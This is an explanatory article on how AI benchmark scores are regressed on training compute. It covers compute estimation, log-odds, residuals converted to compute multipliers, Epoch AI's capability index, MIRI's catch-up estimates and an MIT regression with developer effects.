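# Regressing AI capability on training compute across developers and countries

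## How capability is regressed on training compute

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts the text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. This relationship is regular enough that researchers can fit a line to the scores and training compute of many models, using regression to estimate how much scores differ with compute.

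The fitted line estimates how much better a laboratory's model should be if it trains with ten times another's compute. A model may turn out better or worse than the line predicts. Whether that deviation can be treated as a measure of the developer's talent, or of some technique it keeps to itself, depends on how researchers got the compute figure, how they scaled the scores, and how steep the line is.

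### Counting the operations

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so the regressions largely use estimates. The standard estimate is based on the number of parameters in a model, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D. Tokens are the word fragments into which software splits text before training.

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from following one token through the network. On the way forward each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations per parameter. The training procedure then works backward to find how each parameter should change, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of this backward pass at about twice that of the forward one. Two plus four is six. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models and what went into them.)

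Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For a later flagship model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and Meta's own total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵. The match is reassuring, though Meta may well have used the same formula.

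Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model, so a small model can take more compute to train than a much larger one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an estimate of 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is slightly more than for Llama 2 70B, which has about 17 times as many parameters, because Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens.

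Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak which the run achieved, known as utilisation. Touvron and colleagues report 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run at full speed would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. No run reaches full speed, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs, which here means between 5.8 × 10²³ and 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND figure falls inside that range, at a utilisation of about 43%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about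 utilisation, and sometimes about the number format too. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported that the European Commission's worked examples include one model counted by parameters and tokens and another by chip-hours.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts perform no arithmetic for that token. Both *UberWeb* and Epoch AI count only active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active ones, using the total overstates its training compute tenfold and makes its capability look low for the compute used to train it.

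These errors matter only when they differ from model to model. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, all the points would shift sideways by the same amount, and the slope and deviations would not change. In practice, the estimates vary widely in quality. Epoch AI grades its own as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90% confidence, and the factor-of-31 grade is common where a developer has disclosed almost nothing. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It warns that analysts must exclude those estimates from any regression of benchmarks on compute, because the scores would then be partly used to predict themselves.

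### From percentages to log-odds

A straight line is an awkward fit for percentage scores because they can't exceed 100%. If each tenfold increase in compute added 19 points, a model at 50% would go to 69%, then 88%, then 107%. Real scores rise slowly at the bottom of the scale, fastest in the middle, and level off near the top.

Converting scores to log-odds straightens the S-shaped curve that relates them to compute. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers, p, divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 85% has 1.73, and scores below 50% have negative log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to them never predicts a score below 0% or above 100%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*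 (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this link between compute and scores, following earlier studies that found the S-shaped curve.

The fitted line is then

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where b, the slope, is the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated a slope of 0.79 from 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

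With that slope, the number of points a model gains from ten times the compute depends on its starting score. A model at 50% has log-odds of 0, and ten times the compute raises them to 0.79, which is a score of about 69% and a gain of 19 points. A model at 85% goes from 1.73 to 2.52, or about 93%, a gain of 8 points. In both cases the odds multiply by 2.2. Mertens and colleagues enter Llama 2 70B at 30.2%, so a counterpart with ten times its compute would score about 49%.

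That 30.2% is already adjusted for guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets some answers right on a multiple-choice test, so analysts subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale the remainder to run from 0 to 100%. With ten options per question, the expected score from guessing is 10%, so a raw score of 55% becomes (55 − 10) / 90, or 50%. The adjustment gives a model that knows nothing an expected score of zero, but log-odds are undefined for any model that scores at or below chance.

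Log-odds also have a drawback near the top of a benchmark, where a small difference in score can look like a large difference in compute. Going from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.70, which at a slope of 0.79 equals nearly eight times the compute. A few questions with wrong answer keys can move a score by one point, enough to produce such a difference.

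### Residuals and compute multipliers

No model falls exactly on the regression line. A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the regression predicts, measured here in log-odds. A model with a residual of 0.5 scores 62% where the regression predicts 50%, or 90% where it predicts 85%.

Half a unit of log-odds conveys little to most people, so researchers restate the residual as a quantity of compute. Let a model with training compute C stand r above the line. The question is by what factor M an ordinary model, one exactly on the line, would have to increase its compute to reach the same score:

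a + b × log₁₀(M × C) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + r

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the terms in a and C cancel and leave b × log₁₀(M) = r. Hence

M = 10^(r / b)

The compute multiplier is 10 raised to the power of a model's residual divided by the slope. A residual of 0.5 and a slope of 0.79 give 10^0.63, or 4.3, which some may interpret as the developer using compute 4.3 times as efficiently as its peers. A model below the regression line has a negative residual and a multiplier under 1.

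The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so a smaller slope magnifies the effect of a given residual. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the regression to major developers and split their models at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 for the lower-compute half and 0.467 for the higher-compute half. The table applies three slopes, including these two, to the same residuals.

| Slope (log-odds per tenfold compute) | Residual of 0.25 | Residual of 0.5 | Residual of 1.0 |
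|---|---|---|---|
| 1.096 | 1.7x | 2.9x | 8.2x |
| 0.79 | 2.1x | 4.3x | 18x |
| 0.467 | 3.4x | 11.8x | 138x |

Depending on the slope, a model that beats its prediction by 0.5 is thus worth anything from 2.9 to 11.8 times its compute. The multiplier is larger where the line is shallow, because extra compute raises capability less there and matching even a modest lead would take a lot of it. A large multiplier can therefore come from an impressive model or a shallow line, and a reader who has only the multiplier cannot tell which. The answer to the opening question also depends on the slope. From a start of 50%, tenfold compute leads to 75% on the steepest of these slopes and to 61% on the shallowest.

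Even a single slope is quite uncertain. Mertens and colleagues report a standard error of 0.19 for their slope of 0.79. Moving the slope by one standard error in either direction changes the 4.3 to between 3.2 and 6.9, and moving it by two changes it to between about 2.7 and 17. Because of the exponent, these ranges extend much further above 4.3 than below it.

The idea of expressing an improvement as an amount of training compute predates this regression. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, such as access to a calculator, as how much more training compute the plain model would have needed to match the enhanced model's score. They caution that an enhancement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because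 extra compute tends to help with many kinds of task, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. The same caution applies to a residual from a single test. But Davidson and colleagues know what produced their gain, since they start from a specific technique, whereas the regression doesn't show what produced a residual.

### What a residual can contain

A model can be above the line because of better algorithms, better data, more skilful engineering, teacher compute, preparation for the test, an error in the compute estimate, or chance. If a model is 0.5 above a line with a slope of 0.79, several of these factors could each explain the whole gap.

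Algorithms improve with time, so a newer model has an advantage over an older one regardless of who built it. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model 16 months newer than its comparators needs a quarter of the compute for the same performance. That advantage is equivalent to 0.48 log-odds, nearly the whole residual. The halving time is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, and it is based on how well models predict text rather than how well they do on exams. Analysts can control for advances that all developers share by adding the release date to the regression, but this doesn't remove the effect of advances that one developer keeps private.

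Direct evidence shows that training data matters but does not explain everything. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the documented design choices of 92 open models, including the mix of web text, code and books in the training data, and compared predictions of benchmark scores with and without this information. Including it cut the average error on every benchmark they tried, by 3 to 28%, but most of the error remained. On HumanEval, a programming test, the average error fell from 8.1 points to 6.9. Most of the influential features concerned data or scale, while architectural choices unrelated to scale had minor effects. Some of the remaining error must come from details that no developer documents.

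Skill is the hardest of these to isolate because nobody can measure it independently of the scores. Mertens and colleagues list "engineering excellence" alongside fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets and teacher models as things an efficient developer may have, but their regression does not separate them. In practice, analysts use "skill" to mean whatever remains after they account for everything else, which they can rarely do completely.

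When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a practice known as distillation, the small model benefits from compute that 6ND does not count. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. Adding the compute the teacher used to produce its outputs brings this to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, or 4.3 times the original figure. With a slope of 0.79, counting all of this compute would remove a residual of 0.5, the size under discussion. It is not clear how much should be counted. The teacher may have been trained anyway and may have taught several other students, so attributing all its compute to one of them seems excessive, but leaving it out entirely seems to undercount. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations improved results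 on a range of benchmarks as much as about ten times the training compute would have, while directly requiring only about 2.5% of the training compute.

Preparation for the test ranges from practice on questions of the same type to having seen the questions themselves. A model that would otherwise get half the answers right reaches 62% if it has memorised the answers to only a quarter of the questions, which again gives a residual of 0.5. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training (the further training that follows the main run), data curation and the period of release as factors that weaken the relationship between compute and scores, and preparation can affect scores through all three.

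Missing a factor of 4.3 in the compute estimate would have the same effect, and an error of that size is well within the range of Epoch AI's middle confidence grade. Compute used after training also causes problems. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and training compute doesn't include that computation, so these models would tend to land above the regression line. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them for this reason.

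Chance is the easiest explanation for a residual to quantify. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model whose true success rate is 50% will typically score within 0.16 log-odds of its true level, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute either way. Chance alone would seldom give a single model a residual of 0.5, but it becomes a better explanation when someone has picked the most impressive of a hundred models. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the same calculation gives 0.02 log-odds, which is small enough to ignore.

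### Released models and controlled experiments

The phrase "scaling law" is used for both controlled scaling experiments and regressions across released models. In a controlled experiment, one team trains a series of models with the same architecture, data and training procedure, and varies only the scale. If the larger models do better, scale is the reason. Released models differ in nearly everything else as well as compute, so if the models trained with more compute do better, compute may not be the reason.

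Ruan and colleagues gathered 77 base models from 21 families, a family being one developer's models of several sizes built to a common recipe, and condensed about eight benchmarks into a few general measures of capability. Within each family that had a consistent recipe, the main measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The lines differed between families, which they interpret as differences in how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. This is encouraging for comparing developers, but in their formulation each family has its own slope as well as its own starting level. If two developers' lines have different slopes, the gap between them changes with scale, and no single compute multiplier describes it.

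When an analyst pools the families, the slope also reflects differences in data and staff, because developers that can afford ten times the compute can usually also afford better data and more engineers. Suppose that tenfold compute alone adds 0.6 log-odds, and that the better data and staff that tend to accompany it add another 0.2. The fitted slope will then be 0.8. That slope is suitable for forecasting the next well-funded laboratory, but it is too high for a laboratory given ten times the chips and nothing else, which will gain only 0.6 and then seem to have underperformed. Errors in the compute estimates generally have the opposite effect, flattening the fitted line.

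Least-squares regression, the usual method, makes the residuals uncorrelated with compute by construction. If developers with more compute also tend to have more talented staff, the slope absorbs that part of talent's effect. Talent then affects a developer's residual only to the extent that it is unusual for that amount of compute. A developer with excellent engineers and a very large amount of compute may therefore fall exactly on the regression line.

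Adding terms for the developer and the release date, as Mertens and colleagues do, removes some of this, because the slope then depends mostly on comparisons between models from the same developer and period. These terms don't account for differences between one developer's own models or for models that were never released. Liu and colleagues note that unreleased models are missing from their own sample, and that developers are more likely to release a model that did well. They describe their findings as observational and say that causal claims need experiments.

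The researchers tested whether the proportions of code and web text in training data had the effects suggested by their regression on 92 models. They trained models of 460 million parameters on mixtures that varied each proportion. The results largely agreed with the regression, with one partial exception on a test of truthfulness. Each run used 10 billion tokens and about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Repeating the test at the scale of Llama 2 70B would take about 30,000 times as much compute per mixture.

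## Epoch AI's fits: single benchmarks and a composite index

Epoch AI first compared capability with training compute one benchmark at a time, and later used an index that combines dozens of benchmarks. The single-benchmark fits are easier to interpret because their slopes are in percentage points, but they stop being useful once models get nearly every question right.

### GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

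In 2025 Epoch AI plotted accuracy on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, against estimated training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, so guessing scores about 25%. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition math problems. Models must write their own answers, so guessing scores close to zero. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models scored near chance on GPQA Diamond, and some scored worse because they failed to follow the question format. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

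These slopes, converted to log-odds, are close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. After correcting for guessing, a rise from 38% to 50% on GPQA Diamond is an increase of 0.87, and a rise from 30% to 47% on MATH Level 5 is an increase of 0.73.

Three open-weight models in Epoch AI's data show the wide scatter in MATH Level 5 scores. Their compute estimates are all 7.8 or 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 22%, its successor Llama 3.1 70B scored 39%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 58%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 36-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is equivalent to about 130 times as much compute. It is implausible that Alibaba was generally that much more efficient than Meta. Mathematics scores probably respond strongly to specialised training data and post-training, which can change a great deal while compute stays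 the same.

The two Llama models support this reading. Meta released them three months apart, and the newer one scored 17 points higher on MATH Level 5, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute on that benchmark's slope. It scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond, equivalent to a 3.8-fold increase. Epoch AI lists standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.3 points for the two GPQA scores, so the 7-point gain may be partly noise.

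Newer models tend to do better than older ones of equal training compute. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-R1 (China), Phi-4 (United States) and Mistral Small 3 (France) as examples, and attributes their advantage to algorithmic progress. That term covers quite different methods. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that spends extra compute on each answer, while Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text generated by other models.

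Newer models already had a large advantage before those three appeared. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eleven months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with a twentieth of that compute. The GPT-4 estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower bound of Epoch AI's 90% interval is eight times DeepSeek-V2's compute.

Neither benchmark now leaves much room for a fit of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81% on MATH Level 5 in September 2024. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023 and Grok 4 at 87% two years later. At the fitted slopes, another tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 81% to 98% on MATH Level 5 and from 87% to 99% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's composite index still includes both benchmarks, along with harder tests that can distinguish the models these two no longer separate.

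### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score, which Epoch AI estimates from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

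log-odds(score) = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In the paper's units, GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, they should score 33% and 88%. With a steepness of 1, they should score 44% and 66%.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The method works despite the missing pairings because models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks to one another. The capabilities of an early model and a recent one can thus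 be compared even if the two share no benchmarks, provided that enough models in between were tested on benchmarks from both periods.

The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness would leave the predictions unchanged, as would adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between ECI scores have meaning, and a gain of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

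Epoch AI's current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It requires at least four benchmark scores per model, corrects for guessing, and adjusts for known errors in the tests. If a model has scores at several levels of thinking effort, it uses the highest, which favours reasoning models when models are compared at equal training compute.

The ECI calculation uses neither training compute nor release date, so regressing ECI on compute is not circular as long as researchers exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores.

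By contrast, Ruan and colleagues related capability to compute in what they call an observational scaling law, which they used to forecast results on harder tasks. For example, they could use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Epoch AI's index includes no such law and reduces capability to one number, which makes capability easier to track over several years but hides specialisation.

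That loss affects comparisons between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer's position on ECI thus depends partly on which skills the benchmarks emphasise, and a developer that concentrates on programming may look less efficient on ECI than on a programming test.

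### From the index to a slope

To relate capability to training compute, F, Ho and colleagues use the equation

C = k × ln(F) + q

Here k is the slope and q stands for algorithmic quality, which includes everything that raises capability at fixed compute. Across all models with compute estimates, the paper estimates k at 0.22 per unit of the natural logarithm, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. Within three families of Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same and only the scale varies, the average k is 0.168.

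In another regression, which adds the release date, capability rises by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute. Ho and colleagues equate this to needing about 20 times less compute each year for the same capability. The two numbers agree only if k is about 0.12, because e^(0.37/0.12) is roughly 20.

These slopes can be converted to ECI points, but the conversion is a rough calculation from published values, not an Epoch AI figure. A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.303 to ln(F), and therefore 2.303 × k capability units. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 points above it on the public index, so one unit is worth about 24 points. Using the October 2024 version instead gives about 29 points per unit. The ranges in the table reflect only the choice between these two versions.

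| Basis of the estimate | k | Capability units per tenfold compute | ECI points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.51 | 12–15 |
| Within Llama families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 9–11 |
| Regression that includes release date | about 0.12 | 0.28 | 7–8 |

The first slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because it also reflects the better algorithms of newer models. Including the date should correct this, but compute has risen so steadily over time that the regression cannot separate their effects with much confidence. The Llama estimate avoids this problem by holding the training recipe constant, but it rests on 12 models from one company.

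A model 5 ECI points above the line has a compute multiplier of 2.6 if a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, and 5.2 if it adds 7.

### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, developers would have had to increase training compute about fifteenfold every year to produce that rise from compute alone. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year, so much of the overall rise came with reasoning models.

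Ho and colleagues use their equation to measure how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and data. They take the average slope from the three Llama families, 0.168, and calculate q for every other model by subtracting k × ln(F) from its capability. Among the models that set new capability records, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

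e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is the same conversion as for the compute multiplier, but with a year's progress in place of the residual. The annual factor is 4 with the k of 0.20 from the Llama 2 family, and 20 with the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of Llama 3.1's low slope, which they could not explain, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Their intervals across the three families run from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

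The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates how much less compute later developers need each year to match an existing capability. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates but measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each capability level, it takes the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. A line fitted through those models gives the annual fall in compute. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

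Part of the gap between 6 and 60 comes from what each analysis counts. A developer that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and copy methods that others have already shown to work. MIRI includes those advantages because it expects new developers to have them in practice. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how efficiently a final training run turns compute into capability, so they excluded distilled models where they could identify them. Putting those models back only changed their estimate from 6 to 5, so distillation alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

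The method probably matters more. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues applied much the same procedure as MIRI to their own capability scores and obtained a median of 10, with results from 2 to 400. The procedure always fits its lines to the models with the least compute, often only a handful per line. If Epoch AI has underestimated a model's compute, that model is more likely to be selected, and progress looks faster than it was.

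The starting point of each line can also mislead. At one capability level, the first model in MIRI's data is xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated order of magnitude less. The line for this level implies an annual factor of about 30,000, but MIRI acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times as efficient in that week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the whole analysis reduces the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so these two models do not account for the high estimate.

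MIRI also compared two of Alibaba's models directly. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. This corresponds to at least a fortyfold gain in training efficiency a year. However, the newer model generates many more tokens to reach its answers, so some of the compute saved in training is used when the model runs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of several of these studies, estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It acknowledges a problem with one earlier model, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. That assumption directly affects comparisons between developers. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the estimates in either direction, and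 that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

The same article questions whether a single slope is enough. In one set of experiments, a transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such gains continue to grow with scale, better algorithms make the line steeper as well as higher, and some gains that seem to come from new inventions come from using existing ones at larger scale. The experiments used far less compute than current models, so it is uncertain how well the results apply above 10²⁴ FLOP.

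### Models without a compute estimate

All these fits can use only models with training compute estimates, and many of the leading closed models have no usable estimate. Epoch AI's GPQA data has no compute values for the Claude models or GPT-4o, and Epoch AI warns that its trends exclude top performers such as o1. The remaining models are mostly open-weight or older.

The effect on the slope depends on where the missing models would lie. Suppose that the visible models form two groups of equal size, one averaging an ECI of 118 at 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 130 at 10²⁵, which gives a slope of 12, and that a third group of the same size, made up of closed models, used 10²⁶ FLOP. If the closed models average 142, they are on the same line, and leaving them out makes the slope less precise without biasing it. If they average 148, perhaps because the richest laboratories also have the best algorithms,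 the slope for all the models is 15. The visible slope is then too shallow, and the compute multipliers based on it are too large. If the closed models average only 136, the full slope is 9, so the visible slope is too steep and the multipliers are too small.

The direction is therefore unknown to anyone outside the closed laboratories. The selection of small models may also affect the fit. Epoch AI prioritizes evaluating models near the frontier, so its coverage of small models is patchy. If the small models it does evaluate are mostly ones that attracted attention by performing well, the low end of the line is too high and the slope too shallow.

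Missing compute estimates can also make open-weight developers look more efficient than they are. In the GPQA data, GLM-4, a closed model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 36% and has a speculative compute estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also closed, scored 56% and has no estimate. Two other closed models with estimates, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, scored 33% and 34%. The fit therefore compares open-weight models with these weak closed models and omits the best ones. Adding the release date to the fit would not fix this, because GLM-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out two days apart in June 2024.

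A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's announcement of the index, noticed that the best open-weight models appeared to use about a tenth as much training compute as the best closed ones. A reply suggested that this was mainly because compute data for closed models is limited, especially for recent ones, and because closed developers pay less attention to models trained with under 10²⁵ FLOP.

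A single missing compute estimate, such as o1's, can create such a gap. MIRI points out that o1 would have reached Grok 3's capability level first, and plausibly with less compute. Suppose Grok 3 used 30 times as much compute as an open-weight model with the same score, and o1 used only three times as much as that model. Without o1 in the data, the open-weight developer would appear to have a thirtyfold advantage, although its advantage over the most efficient closed competitor is threefold.

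MIRI concludes that the omission makes its measured rate of catch-up too high. But in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic of the method said he would usually expect missing proprietary models to make such estimates too low.

Benchmark optimisation may add to open-weight developers' apparent advantage. Epoch AI reports some evidence that they optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would raise their models' ECI without an equal gain in general ability. Both effects would also make China look better than it is relative to the United States, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are mostly closed.

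## The MIT regression of 809 models with developer effects

Epoch AI's fits put all developers on the same line, so a company's advantage shows up only as a group of residuals above it. Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave each major developer its own term. They wanted to know whether the leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning private techniques that get better models out of the same compute, or simply use more compute than everyone else.

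### The 809 models

The dataset covers models released between October 2022 and March 2025 that have a score on MMLU-Pro. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, ran until March 2025. Hugging Face tested all the models the same way, but its leaderboard includes no closed models and lacks several of the largest open ones. The researchers therefore added 87 models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those scores for their own models.

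The researchers estimated training compute as 6ND, collecting token counts by hand from model pages and release papers. Developers of large closed models rarely publish these counts, so for 16 models the researchers took both parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain, but without them the dataset would lose important frontier models such as GPT-4.5.

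Most of the 809 models are not independent. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, and 770 leaderboard entries are one of these or a further-trained version of one. They gave each further-trained version its base model's token count. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers, so many of the others are probably Llama or Qwen models that someone else fine-tuned, with training compute that Meta or Alibaba paid for. Small developers are the baseline for all the developer effects, so comparing Meta with the baseline partly means comparing it with people who started from Meta's models.

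### The equation

The regression is

log-odds(score) = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

The score is the MMLU-Pro score corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term measures shared progress, which is the gain at fixed compute common to all developers in later periods. It takes one value for each of three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The earliest period is the baseline, with a value of zero.

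The developer term takes one value for each of the ten major developers. Other developers fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute is the baseline.

The regression's prediction for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the sum of four terms. The constant is −21.10. The dataset lists the model's training compute as 10^27.6 FLOP, an outside estimate, which contributes 21.78 at a slope of 0.789. The latest period adds 0.69 and the OpenAI term adds 0.81. The total is 2.17 in log-odds, or a score of about 90%. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, which is 1.70 in log-odds, so its residual is −0.47.

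The period and developer terms also affect the slope. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the same scores using compute alone, and its slope works out to about 1.01 per tenfold increase in compute. The two fitting methods are not identical, but a fall from 1.01 to 0.79 would be expected if newer models and better developers also tend to use more compute.

### How much of the variation each term accounts for

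Compute, period and developer together account for 53% of the variation in log-odds. These terms overlap, so the share credited to each depends on the order in which they enter the regression. Suppose compute alone accounted for 40% of the variation, developers alone for 22%, and both together for 50%. Compute would add 40 percentage points if it entered before developers and 28 if it entered after them. A Shapley decomposition averages over all possible orders, which in this example gives compute 34% and developers 16%.

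With this method, Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation to compute and about 14% to developers, while 47% is unexplained. Shared progress accounts for the remaining 7% or so, and its share ranges from 3 to 10% across the samples they tried. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute accounts for 45% of the variation and 36% is unexplained.

These shares of the variation depend on how much each factor varied in this sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as a model at the 5th, while the release dates span only two and a half years. In a sample of models trained with similar amounts of compute, compute would account for much less of the variation, even if ten times the compute still raised the log-odds by 0.79.

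Even within companies, scores vary widely in ways the regression doesn't explain. Among the major developers' models, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile residuals is equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute, or about 1.27 in log-odds. Two models from the same company, released in the same period and trained with the same compute, could thus score 35% and 65%. The 41-fold figure pools all ten developers, so it doesn't describe any one of them, and some of it must come from errors in the compute estimates.

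Log-odds also exaggerate differences among the weakest models. Two models that score 1% and 2% after the correction for guessing differ by 0.70 in log-odds, as much as all the shared progress over the study period. The full sample contains many small models, and a few with scores near zero can strongly influence the fit.

### Shared progress of 7.5x

The coefficient for the latest period is 0.692, which converts to a compute multiplier of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A developer in the earliest period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the latest period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so this is roughly a factor of 3.5 a year.

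That agrees well with other estimates. A 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists several, including a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3x based on falling prices.

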